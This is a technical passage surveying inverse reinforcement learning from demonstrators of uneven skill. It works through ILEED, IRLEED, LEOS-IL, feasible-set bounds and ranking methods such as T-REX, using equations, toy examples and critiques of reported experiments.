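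Demonstrator i's skill in state s, ρᵢ(s), depends on how well a vector describing the demonstrator matches a vector describing the state. ILEED fits these vectors and the policy π* together by maximum likelihood.

In one test, three simulated demonstrators had each mastered one of three grid tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned an average reward of 0.70. The best demonstrator earned 0.44, and behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the recorded action in each state, earned 0.10. In another test, only one demonstrator in ten was competent, and ILEED earned 0.91 on a grid with obstacles, against 0.18 for behavioural cloning. Part of that difference is not due to the demonstrators' skill, because cloning earned only 0.63 when all ten were competent. Still, one good demonstrator was enough for ILEED, because the other nine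 acted at random and their errors did not consistently favour any action over the correct one.

### IRLEED: a separate β and a separate reward error

IRLEED, which Beliaev and Pedarsani presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, adds errors that do have a direction. The learner needs to know who produced each demonstration, but not how good anyone is. The shared reward is θ · f(s, a), where f(s, a) is a list of features and θ a list of weights. Demonstrator i instead pursues (θ + εᵢ) · f(s, a), where εᵢ is their personal error. Beliaev and Pedarsani call this side of skill accuracy, and they call βᵢ precision. The demonstrator's policy follows from three equations:

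Qᵢ(s, a) = (θ + εᵢ) · f(s, a) + γ × E[Vᵢ(s′)]

Vᵢ(s) = (1/βᵢ) × log Σₐ exp(βᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a))

Prᵢ(a | s) = exp(βᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s))).

These are the Boltzmann formulas with one change: the value of a state now allows for the demonstrator's own future randomness. The objective is the log-likelihood of all recorded actions,

L(θ, ε, β) = Σᵢ Σₜ log Prᵢ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the inner sum runs over every step that demonstrator i recorded. The learner estimates θ, every εᵢ and every βᵢ jointly. Let gᵢ be the discounted feature totals in demonstrator i's data minus the totals that the current model predicts for them. The gradients are then

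- for θ: Σᵢ βᵢ × gᵢ
- for εᵢ: βᵢ × gᵢ
- for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · gᵢ.

The shared weights therefore respond more to precise demonstrators. βᵢ goes up if demonstrator i scores higher than their modelled policy on the reward function that the model attributes to them, and down if they score lower. The basic algorithm runs as follows.

1. Solve for each demonstrator's policy under the current θ, εᵢ and βᵢ.
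2. Simulate these policies and compute each gᵢ.
3. Update θ, and repeat the first two steps until θ settles.
4. Update every εᵢ and βᵢ, then return to the first step. The grid experiments used two such rounds.
5. Discard the personal parameters and train the final policy on θ alone.

The likelihood alone allows the fit to set θ to zero and explain each demonstrator with its own εᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise the squared size of the errors when they use neural networks. In the two-action example, with every β held at 1, the data imply a personal Δ of 3 for the expert and −1.39 for each biased novice. A weak squared penalty makes the shared Δ the average of the personal ones. With three biased novices, this average is (3 − 3 × 1.39) / 4 ≈ −0.29, so the two actions are still ranked in the wrong order. Averaging works when the errors are independent and centred on zero, because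 they then tend to cancel.

For larger problems, IRLEED builds on IQ-Learn, which represents both the reward and the policy with a single action-value function Q. IRLEED adds a βᵢ and a small network for each demonstrator, and models that demonstrator's personal error in Q or in the policy network rather than directly in the reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani first compared IRLEED with maximum-entropy IRL on a grid world, using 121 combinations of demonstrator precision and accuracy. Each dataset had five simulated demonstrators with 40 trajectories each. IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more reward on average, and the gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate. In one illustrated dataset, the demonstrators visited one corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL overestimated that corner's reward, and IRLEED largely corrected the error.

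Three simulated demonstrators supplied each Lunar Lander dataset. For the setting where the learner could not practise in the environment, the table gives the learned policy's return divided by the best demonstrator's return.

| Random action noise | Errors in the perceived values | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Yes | No | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
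| No | Yes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| No | No | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED helps most when both kinds of error are present and has no advantage on clean data. In Cartpole, a simpler balancing task, it reached 1.56 with both kinds of error, compared with 1.38 for ILEED and 0.96 for IQ-Learn. These tests favour IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators followed nearly the same formula that it fits, and each had an independent random error. They do not show what happens when several demonstrators err in the same direction.

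The Atari tests combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn and 802 and 5,511 for ILEED. The humans had outscored the program, but their recordings were hard to use because the frame rate and colours differed from those of the test environment. IRLEED was therefore handling something closer to faulty recording than to poor skill. All the learned policies scored well below the demonstrators, whose average scores were at least 1,285 in Space Invaders and 14,760 in Qbert.

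A final test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with one trajectory each from a good, a mediocre and a very poor policy. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than IQ-Learn did, but less than from the good trajectory alone. The method is meant to recover a reward, yet outside the grid world Beliaev and Pedarsani measured only how well the resulting policy performed. They give no guarantee that IRLEED's reward is closer to the true reward than the one ordinary IRL recovers.

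### General skill and skill in a particular situation

Real novices often make the same mistakes, so ILEED's random actions and IRLEED's independent errors are convenient simplifications. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for shared mistakes with a method called LEOS-IL, which assumes that each demonstrator's data come from a mixture of an optimal policy and a single suboptimal policy that all demonstrators share. The suboptimal policy can be anything, including a consistent bad habit.

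The method estimates each demonstrator's general skill αᵢ, which is the share of their recorded state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. It also estimates an optimality score x(s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s comes from that policy. The score depends on the state and action but not on the demonstrator, so the method does not model one demonstrator as good at stairs and another as good at doors.

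Nobody labels the data as good or bad. Instead, a classifier learns to guess which demonstrator produced each pair. Let μᵢ be demonstrator i's share of the data. With the default settings, the model says that

Pr(demonstrator i | s, a) is proportional to μᵢ × [αᵢ × x + (1 − αᵢ) × (1 − x)].

Suppose two demonstrators with α = 0.9 and α = 0.1 supply equal amounts of data. A pair with a score of 1 then comes from the first with probability 0.9, and a pair with a score of 0 comes from the second with probability 0.9. So actions that appear mostly in skilled demonstrators' data are probably good. Training starts from random values of αᵢ, then alternates between fitting the scores given the skills and resetting each αᵢ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with a score above 0.5. If the skills end up nearly equal, training starts again from new random values.

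The formula stays the same if every αᵢ becomes 1 − αᵢ and every x becomes 1 − x. We can therefore use the data to separate two groups of actions, but not to determine which group is the good one. Pan and colleagues asked an expert to check five pairs to resolve this, and found that checking only one worked about as well. The method also requires that the demonstrators differ in skill, and that some pairs certainly come from the optimal policy and others certainly from the suboptimal one.

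In a second stage, an agent trains in the environment with −log(1 − x) as its reward, while the method keeps correcting the scores. The useful output is the agent's policy. Pan and colleagues state that they do not aim to recover or transfer a reward, and the scores become unreliable late in training, when the agent's behaviour starts to resemble the good demonstrations.

The LEOS-IL experiments used four simulated robots, with six demonstrators supplying 5,000 pairs each. Skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table compares LEOS-IL's returns with those of the best competing method trained on the same mixed data.

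| Robot | Optimal policy | LEOS-IL, wide range of skill | Best competitor, wide range | LEOS-IL, low skill | Best competitor, low skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

These gains are large, and they show that good data need not be the majority, since only a tenth of the pairs in the low-skill test came from the optimal policy. The estimated skills were almost exact in the wide-range test. In the low-skill test they were too high by 0.03 to 0.13 but in the right order, and the second stage removed most of the resulting mislabelling. On Ant, the share of supposedly optimal pairs that really were optimal rose from 52% to 98%.

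The comparison somewhat favours the method. ILEED, one of the competitors, trains without interacting with the environment, and its policies got worse during training. Its best intermediate policy on Swimmer earned a return of 345, but its last five averaged 17. The datasets also match the assumed mixture exactly, because Pan and colleagues built them by drawing pairs from one good and one bad policy. The second stage also requires a setting for the fraction of the data to treat as optimal. They used the true value, which someone with real recordings would have to guess. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 in the low-skill test on Ant cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757.

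### When the data determine the answer

Suppose the model has only a βᵢ for each person, and N demonstrators each face the same C two-action decisions many times. The data supply N × C log-odds. The model has N + C − 1 free parameters, which are N skills and C reward differences, minus one for the overall scale. With two demonstrators and two decisions, there are four observations and three unknowns, so the data can determine the unknowns and even contradict the model. Under the model, if the expert's log-odds are six times the novice's at one decision, they must be six times the novice's at every other.

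Demonstrators must also have some decisions in common. In the earlier example, only the expert faced A and only the novice faced B, so nothing connects the two scales, and fitting separate β values cannot show that B matters more. At least one demonstrator must also behave non-randomly. If everyone chooses uniformly at random, the reward differences could all be zero and the skills could be anything. Virk and colleagues prove versions of these conditions for their games. Once the length of the weight vector is known, the weights and the temperature are unique exactly when play is not uniformly random and the decisions vary enough to separate the effect of each weight.

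ILEED can also confuse skill with scale. If the expert picks the better action 95% of the time and the novice picks it 62% of the time, two explanations fit. The optimal policy may always pick that action, which gives skills of 0.91 and 0.24, or it may pick it 95% of the time, which gives skills of 1 and 0.27. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique if the learner already knows how states are related and these relations link the skills in different states tightly enough. In practice, ILEED has to learn these relations too.

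In problems with several steps, the freedom to add terms in Φ to the reward also remains. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing two agents with the same reward can remove this freedom if their discount factors or environment dynamics differ suitably. Differences in β alone cannot remove it, because the Φ terms cancel in the Boltzmann formula for every β.

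The counting argument no longer holds when each demonstrator has a personal reward error εᵢ, because behaviour depends only on the sum of θ and εᵢ. Separating the two requires information from outside the data, such as knowing that one demonstrator is unbiased or that errors average out across people. Beliaev and Pedarsani rely on the second idea when they penalise large errors. This fails when most demonstrators share the same mistake, because the penalty is then smallest if the majority is treated as right and the few who disagree as biased.

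Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy fit can follow such a majority even when the data include a nearly optimal demonstrator, and they show this in experiments. In one, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew about a different one of 20 portals on a grid, so 19 of them made the same mistake at any given portal. The maximum-entropy fit used the same β for everyone. Under its reward, truly optimal behaviour had a suboptimality gap of 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all 20, so the extra demonstrators hardly helped. Estimating a separate β for each would probably have changed little, because all 20 were about equally skilled overall. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The reward model that a language model learned from their demonstrations scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, which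 is worse than guessing.

More demonstrations from the same population would not solve this problem, but a small amount of outside information can. With the expert and three biased novices, LEOS-IL's mixture model could separate the two actions because the expert and the novices choose them at such different rates. One answer from a reliable judge would then be enough to establish which action is better, provided that the judge does not share the novices' mistake.

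## Bounding each demonstrator's error instead of modelling it

The feasible-set approach needs only a rough idea of how good each demonstrator is, which people may have even when they cannot say how that demonstrator goes wrong. Someone sets an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, and the learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Beliaev and Pedarsani instead estimate each person's bias and precision from the data. Setting a bound requires no assumption about whether errors are random, systematic or shared, so many demonstrators with the same bad habit cannot simply outvote one good demonstrator. But the bound has to come from outside the data, and it may be wrong.

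### Turning bounds into constraints

An example problem has one state and three actions, with rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. The true reward is (1, 0, 0). Ana splits her choices equally between actions 1 and 2, and Ben splits his equally between actions 1 and 3. Both earn 0.5 on average when the best possible is 1, so ε = 0.5 is exactly right for each.

Under a candidate reward (r₁, r₂, r₃), Ana's gap is the largest of the three numbers minus (r₁ + r₂)/2. If action 1 or 2 is best, this can never exceed 0.5. If action 3 is best, the bound requires

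r₃ − (1 − r₃)/2 ≤ 0.5, which means r₃ ≤ 2/3.

Ana's data therefore remove only the rewards that give action 3 more than 2/3. The reward (0, 1, 0) remains, and under it action 1 is worse than the best action by 1, the largest possible amount. Ben's data remove the rewards that give action 2 more than 2/3. With both demonstrators' data, action 1 is worse than the best action by at most 2/3, a gap it reaches under the rewards (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3).

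More demonstrators like these would not bring the figure to zero. No number of demonstrators with correct bounds can rule out the reward (0, ½, ½), which makes action 1 the worst choice, as long as none of them chooses action 1 more than two thirds of the time.

With many states, the best achievable return is itself unknown, because it depends on the reward. Kim and colleagues handle this with a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its unknowns are the reward r(s, a) and a number v(s) for each state, and they must satisfy

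- r(s, a) ≥ 0, and all r(s, a) sum to 1
- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a
- (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) dₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount factor, dₖ is demonstrator k's occupancy measure and εₖ is the declared bound. The second line forces v(s) to be at least the best achievable return from s. The third requires v, averaged over starting states, to exceed demonstrator k's return by no more than εₖ. The gap is within the bound exactly when some v satisfies both lines, and in that case the true optimal values do too. A grid with 400 cells and five actions has 2,000 unknown rewards and 400 unknown values.

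### What mistakes add to an optimal demonstrator

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier case in which one demonstrator is optimal and the others' errors have known bounds. Its example is a racing team with data from professionals, test drivers and young talents.

If a second demonstrator is nearly optimal but takes a different action from the optimal demonstrator, the two actions cannot differ much in value. In a small example, each reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal demonstrator takes action A₁, and the second demonstrator, whose error is at most 0.5, takes A₂. The optimal demonstrator's choice requires r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). The second demonstrator's bound adds r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining reward functions.

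For longer tasks, let ζ(s, a) be the amount by which action a in state s is worse than the optimal action. Poiani and colleagues prove that demonstrator i's bound is equivalent to

Σₛ nᵢ(s) Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ εᵢ

for every starting state, where nᵢ(s) is the discounted number of times demonstrator i visits s, πᵢ(a | s) is the probability of choosing a there, and the inner sum covers only actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. (They measure the gap from every starting state and leave out the factor 1 − γ.) With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, ζ can be as large as 10 if only the optimal demonstrator is available. If another demonstrator with a bound of 0.5 always takes action a in state s, then ζ(s, a) is at most 0.5. If they take it only once in a hundred visits and never return to s, the limit rises to 50, which is no limit at all. Rare mistakes therefore reveal little about their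 cost, and a demonstrator who copies the optimal one adds nothing.

Sometimes a bound follows from what people know about the demonstrator. If someone acts optimally for the same reward but with discount factor γ′ instead of γ, their gap is at most

2 |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.91, this bound is about 2.2, well below the maximum of 10. For γ′ = 0.95 it is 20, so it restricts nothing. Poiani and colleagues derive a similar bound for a demonstrator who is optimal in a slightly different environment. With γ = 0.9, that bound is useful only if the two environments' transition probabilities differ by less than about 0.056 in total for every state and action.

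The extra demonstrators narrow the set, but they do not reduce the amount of data needed to estimate it. Suppose the learner can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. To estimate the set to accuracy η with failure probability p, any method needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

S × A × (S + log(1/p)) / (η² (1 − γ)²)

queries, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is also the cost with an optimal demonstrator alone. The others add a second requirement, which grows as the probability of their rarest action shrinks, because the learner must estimate how often they take it. Querying every pair equally often is close to the best possible strategy when all the bounds are smaller than that probability.

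Large state spaces are a serious obstacle. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that learning the feasible set can require observing the demonstrator in every state, even when a few known features determine the rewards and transitions. In their example, action 1 earns a reward of θ, a single parameter between −1 and 1, and action 2 always earns 0. A demonstrator who takes action 1 everywhere is optimal for every θ from 0 to 1. A demonstrator who takes action 2 in one state out of a thousand is optimal only for θ = 0, and the learner cannot tell the two demonstrators apart without checking every state.

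Lazzati and colleagues prove the same lower bound for suboptimal demonstrators, but their example is much less worrying in that case. If the declared error bound is 0.1, the first demonstrator is compatible with θ from −0.1 to 1 and the second with θ from about −0.1001 to 1. The sets differ, as the proof requires, but the difference hardly matters. Allowing some error makes the feasible set less sensitive to a rare deviation that nobody observed.

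### Recovery without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator and ask how close the feasible set can still come to the set that an optimal demonstrator would have produced. They measure this by the worst reward that remains:

Gap = the largest suboptimality gap of the truly optimal policy under any feasible reward.

For Ana and Ben the Gap is 2/3. Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set, because it only adds a constraint. The set becomes strictly smaller exactly when the new demonstrator's declared bound is below the largest gap they would have under any previously feasible reward. After Ana, the reward (0, 1, 0) is still feasible and gives Ben a gap of 1, so any bound below 1 on Ben removes that reward.

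This exact condition is awkward to check in a large problem, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler one. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/N, where α is the share of their occupancy on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and N is the number of pairs visited before. This is because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under the reward that equals 1/N on each old pair and zero elsewhere, while the new one falls short of optimal by α/N, so a bound below α/N rules that reward out. For Ben, α = 0.5 and N = 2, so his bound would have to be below 0.25. It is 0.5, so the condition fails even though his data do shrink the set. With thousands of visited pairs, α/N is tiny and the condition will rarely hold.

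Two theorems then bound the Gap from above. The first depends on closeness to optimal behaviour. Write d* for the optimal occupancy measure and choose any weights λₖ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Then

Gap ≤ ‖Σ λₖ dₖ − d*‖₁ + Σ λₖ εₖ,

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all states and actions. The weighted average of the demonstrators has a gap of at most the weighted average of their bounds, and replacing this average by d* changes the return by no more than the distance between them, since no reward exceeds 1. A demonstrator who takes the better of two actions 95% of the time, with ε = 0.05, guarantees a Gap of at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The exact value is 0.053. For Ana and Ben the theorem gives 1.5, which is useless because the Gap never exceeds 1. The right-hand side is never smaller than the smallest ε, so a strong guarantee requires at least one demonstrator with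 a small bound.

The second theorem depends on coverage and does not mention closeness. It guarantees a Gap of at most δ if, for every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy is more than δ suboptimal, there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ such that

- d* is optimal under r′
- demonstrator k's gap under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ
- Σ (r̃ − r′)(d* − dₖ) > 0.

Under r′, demonstrator k is already almost the permitted εₖ below the optimal policy. Under r̃, this gap is larger, and the optimal policy is itself more than δ below the best policy under r̃. Demonstrator k is therefore more than εₖ below that best policy, so r̃ is not feasible. Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if the condition holds for every reward with a gap of δ or more.

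This condition is much harder to meet than the word "coverage" suggests. It implies that the optimal policy has a higher return than demonstrator k under r̃. If r̃ rewards only something that the optimal policy never does, the optimal policy's return is 0, and since rewards are non-negative, no demonstrator can have a lower return. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a Gap smaller than the largest share of discounted time that any policy could spend on such an action. In the corridor with the key and the door, that share is 1, because an agent could wait on the start cell forever, so the theorem, though correct, offers no useful guarantee for a task like this one.

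### Where likelihood and ranking go wrong

The main theoretical argument for the approach is Kim and colleagues' proof that maximum-entropy IRL and a ranking-based method can each remain wrong by a fixed amount on data for which the closeness theorem guarantees an almost perfect feasible set.

The maximum-entropy example has one good demonstrator, who nearly always chooses the better of two actions, and many bad ones, who always choose the worse. The bad demonstrators have ε = 1, which constrains nothing, so the feasible set depends only on the good one. The maximum-entropy fit uses rationality parameters fixed in advance from the declared bounds. If these are 3 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, 12 bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.5. A learner could raise the number needed by setting the parameter close to zero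 for anyone with ε = 1. Estimating the parameters from the data would make the fit worse here, because the bad demonstrators are more consistent than the good one.

The ranking example has three actions and four demonstrators. A perfect demonstrator always takes action 1, two middling ones nearly always take action 2, and a bad one always takes action 3. The ranking method uses only the fact that each of the first three did better than the bad one. Since two of these three comparisons favour action 2, the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to action 2. The feasible set excludes this reward function because the perfect demonstrator has ε = 0.

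This second example is less damaging than it looks, because the ranking omits the most informative comparison. If the data also showed that the perfect demonstrator did better than one of the middling ones, the fitted reward would put action 1 first. Both examples still show that when a method adds up evidence from all demonstrators, the others can outweigh one reliable source, whereas intersecting constraints preserves what that source rules out.

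### Choosing one reward from the set

Training an agent still requires choosing a single reward. The constant reward is feasible under any bounds and has a Gap of zero, so a small Gap does not guarantee that a reward is useful.

Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy that people know, or assume, to be much worse. The chosen reward maximises

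Σ r(s, a) × (average demonstrator occupancy − baseline occupancy).

If no natural baseline exists, they suggest one that acts uniformly at random. For Ana and Ben, the average demonstrator chooses the actions with probabilities (½, ¼, ¼) and the random baseline with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting the baseline from the average gives a positive difference for action 1 and negative differences for the other two, so the rule picks the true reward, (1, 0, 0). Ana's data alone would leave actions 1 and 2 tied.

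However, the rule averages over demonstrators, so the majority again influences the result. In the earlier example, with one expert (right 95% of the time) and three biased novices (right 20% of the time), the four on average pick the better action less often than a random baseline does. With that baseline and the correct bounds of 0.05 and 0.8, the rule selects the feasible reward least favourable to the better action, about 0.474 for the better action and 0.526 for the worse. The expert's bound keeps the error in the reward small, but an agent trained on this reward would always take the worse action. A baseline that always takes the worse action satisfies Kim and colleagues' requirement and leads to the correct reward. Choosing the baseline therefore also requires outside knowledge, and the choice can matter as much as the bounds.

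Other selection rules need no baseline. Lazzati and Metelli use the reward centroid, which is the average of the feasible rewards, and derive explicit formulas for it when a single demonstrator is optimal or follows one of two standard noise models. Averaging over Ana and Ben's feasible set, with every reward weighted equally, gives roughly (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which puts action 1 first by a small margin.

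In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli propose a cautious rule that minimises the worst loss over the set of feasible rewards. For Ana and Ben, an agent following this rule takes action 1 five times in nine and each of the others twice in nine, which limits the loss to 0.44 under any feasible reward. Under the true reward it also loses 0.44, hardly better than the demonstrators' 0.5. The rule has a clearer advantage when the task is to estimate a number. In Lazzati and Metelli's small road simulation, the task was to estimate how strongly someone preferred one policy over another. The true value was 0.39, but six pieces of feedback were consistent with anything between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint of that range, 0.2, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64.

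### Portals and arithmetic tools

The portal grid on which Kim and colleagues showed that maximum entropy fails has 20 by 20 cells, and its portals shorten the way to the goal. At a portal they do not know about, demonstrators follow the best route that ignores all portals. In one case, each demonstrator knows a different portal. In another, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on, so the twentieth is optimal. Each demonstrator supplies 100 trajectories, and the table gives the optimal policy's gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

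| Demonstrators | Method | Mean gap with 1 demonstrator | Mean gap with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The case with one portal each is more interesting because nobody comes close to optimal behaviour. If one person uses a portal and their error stays within a small bound, that rules out rewards under which using it would be a very large mistake, no matter how many others ignore it.

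Kim and colleagues present the fall to 0.043 as a prediction of their coverage theorem, but the theorem cannot explain it. An agent in this grid could walk to a cell near the centre that has no portal and press the teleport button forever, to no effect. Averaged over starting cells, it would spend about 61% of its discounted time doing so, so the theorem cannot guarantee a Gap below 0.61. The table gives figures only for the selected reward, whereas the theorem concerns the worst reward in the set, so much of the improvement may come from the selection rule. The measure also favours rewards that spread their value evenly, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0.

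The experiment with arithmetic tools avoids this last problem because it tests whether the learned scores put a better answer above a worse one. Each problem requires a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide", and each of the five demonstrators wrote a placeholder for any tool they did not know. Kim and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using penalties for breaking the constraints, instead of solving a linear program. The model estimated each action's advantage, meaning how much the action falls short of the best one. A demonstrator's gap is the average shortfall of their actions.

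The test compared the correct solution with a copy that had one wrong tool name. The feasible-set method ranked the correct solution higher in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Its average over all numbers of demonstrators was 70.2%, against 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward. The comparison is not entirely equal, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline solution consisting only of placeholders, which directly marked placeholders as bad. Maximum entropy received only the demonstrations, in which placeholders are common. The experiment supports the combination of bounds, baseline and selection rule, but it does not isolate the effect of the bounds.

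### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

Both experiments used ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues do not report results for other values. The example with Ana and Ben shows what can happen when ε is wrong. In the table, they have the same declared bound, and the last column uses the random baseline.

| Declared ε | Is the true reward feasible? | Worst gap of action 1 | Selected reward |
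|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.2 | No | 0.40 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| 0.5 (correct) | Yes | 0.67 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.83 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

Bounds that are too large are safe but uninformative. At ε = 1 they exclude no rewards, so the correct selection is due entirely to the baseline. Bounds that are too small exclude the true reward without any warning. The worst gap improves as ε falls, because the remaining rewards become more alike, and the set of remaining rewards is never empty, because it always contains the constant reward.

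Errors in the bounds are more dangerous when they are unequal, since equal errors at least treat Ana and Ben alike. If Ana's bound is correct but someone wrongly declares Ben optimal, the selected reward becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5), and an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer action 1 to action 3.

The reward scale also makes the bound ε hard to choose. Because rewards sum to 1, if a reward assigns at most 0.1 to each state-action pair, no demonstrator's gap can exceed 0.1. With ε = 0.1, every such reward is feasible whatever the demonstrators do, even one that is nonzero on only ten of the grid's 2,000 pairs. Knowing that a driver is "within 10% of the best" is therefore not enough to set ε on this scale.

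When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues advise starting with mild values and gradually lowering them while monitoring validation performance and the penalties for broken constraints. Validation helps if there is an independent way to recognise good behaviour. The penalties are weaker evidence. They may rise when tight bounds conflict with the selection rule, but low penalties do not show that the bounds are right, because a reward that is the same for all behaviour breaks no constraints.

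Lazzati and colleagues score each reward by the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under it. If someone chooses a muffin over cake, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for cake is nearly compatible with that choice, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for cake is not. A feasible set for an optimal demonstrator rejects both. A constant reward still gets a perfect score, because the gap under it is always zero. Their algorithm takes one candidate reward at a time and checks whether its score is below a threshold. In problems with suitable features, the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of states.

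To exclude the constant reward, the learner needs evidence that some behaviour is worse than other behaviour. Poiani and colleagues allow a lower bound on a demonstrator's gap as well as an upper one. This works neatly beside an optimal demonstrator, but without one, the feasible rewards can fall into separate pieces that no single linear program describes. Comparisons between demonstrators avoid this problem. If demonstrator i did better than demonstrator j by at least some margin, then

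Σ r(s, a) × (dᵢ(s, a) − dⱼ(s, a)) ≥ margin,

which Kim and colleagues add to the program as one more linear constraint. Suppose Ana did better by at least 0.1 than someone who always takes action 2. Then r₁ must exceed r₂ by at least 0.2, and the worst gap of action 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.40. If Ben also did better by 0.1 than someone who always takes action 3, action 1 is the best action under every reward that remains.

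## Ranking demonstrations to infer a goal beyond the best of them

A person may be able to tell which of two attempts went better even if they cannot quantify the demonstrator's error. Without using such comparisons, a learner that imitates three attempts of different quality ends up somewhere near their average, and ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which all three are nearly optimal. A ranking shows the direction in which the attempts improve, so a learner can continue in that direction and do better than the best of them.

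### A small example

Suppose that three people all take the key route in the corridor, but first wait on the start cell: one of them once, another three times and the last five times. A judge ranks the attempts correctly. The usual model of such judgements, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula applied to a choice between two whole demonstrations A and B:

Pr(A ranks above B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

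where R(A) is the sum of the rewards in A. The learner picks the reward that minimises

loss = −Σ log Pr(A ranks above B),

summed over all pairs in which the judge put A above B. Each pair contributes log(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), which is small when A has a much higher return.

Let the reward be −w for each wait and 0 for everything else. The three pairs differ by two, two and four waits, so the loss is

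2 log(1 + exp(−2w)) + log(1 + exp(−4w)).

This is 2.08 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 1, and it keeps falling as w grows because no comparison contradicts the others. Adding a penalty of w² puts the minimum at w ≈ 0.61. The table also shows a second reward, which subtracts 0.61 for every step before the goal instead of for every wait.

| Attempt | Waits | Steps | Return, charging for waits | Return, charging for steps |
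|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked third | 5 | 9 | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| Ranked second | 3 | 7 | −1.8 | −4.3 |
| Ranked first | 1 | 5 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| Key route without waiting (not demonstrated) | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Shortcut (not demonstrated) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Both rewards give the perfect key route, which nobody demonstrated, a higher return than the best demonstration. They also fit the ranking equally well, because the difference in steps between any two attempts equals the difference in waits. But penalizing waits gives the shortcut the same return as the key route, and penalizing steps gives it a higher one, even though the shortcut sets off the alarm and fails. Among the demonstrations, fewer steps always meant a better attempt. The shortcut is an exception that the ranking doesn't reveal, because all three people fetched the key.

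Adding a fourth attempt that takes the shortcut, and ranking it last, would help. A reward of −1 per step and −10 for setting off the alarm is consistent with all six comparisons and ranks the key route first. The learner can find this reward only if its reward function can depend on whether the alarm goes off.

### T-REX: rankings from a judge

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this loss to train neural networks that compute a reward from what is on the screen or from a robot's state. Their method, T-REX, cuts short, equal-length segments from two demonstrations, labels the one from the better demonstration as better, and trains the network on thousands of such pairs. An agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. A constant reward gives equal-length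 segments equal returns, so it cannot reproduce a strict ranking.

The demonstrations came from an agent at successive stages of its training and were ranked by their true scores. With 12 demonstrations per game and the on-screen score hidden, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Enduro, a racing game, it scored 587, compared with 84 for the best demonstration.

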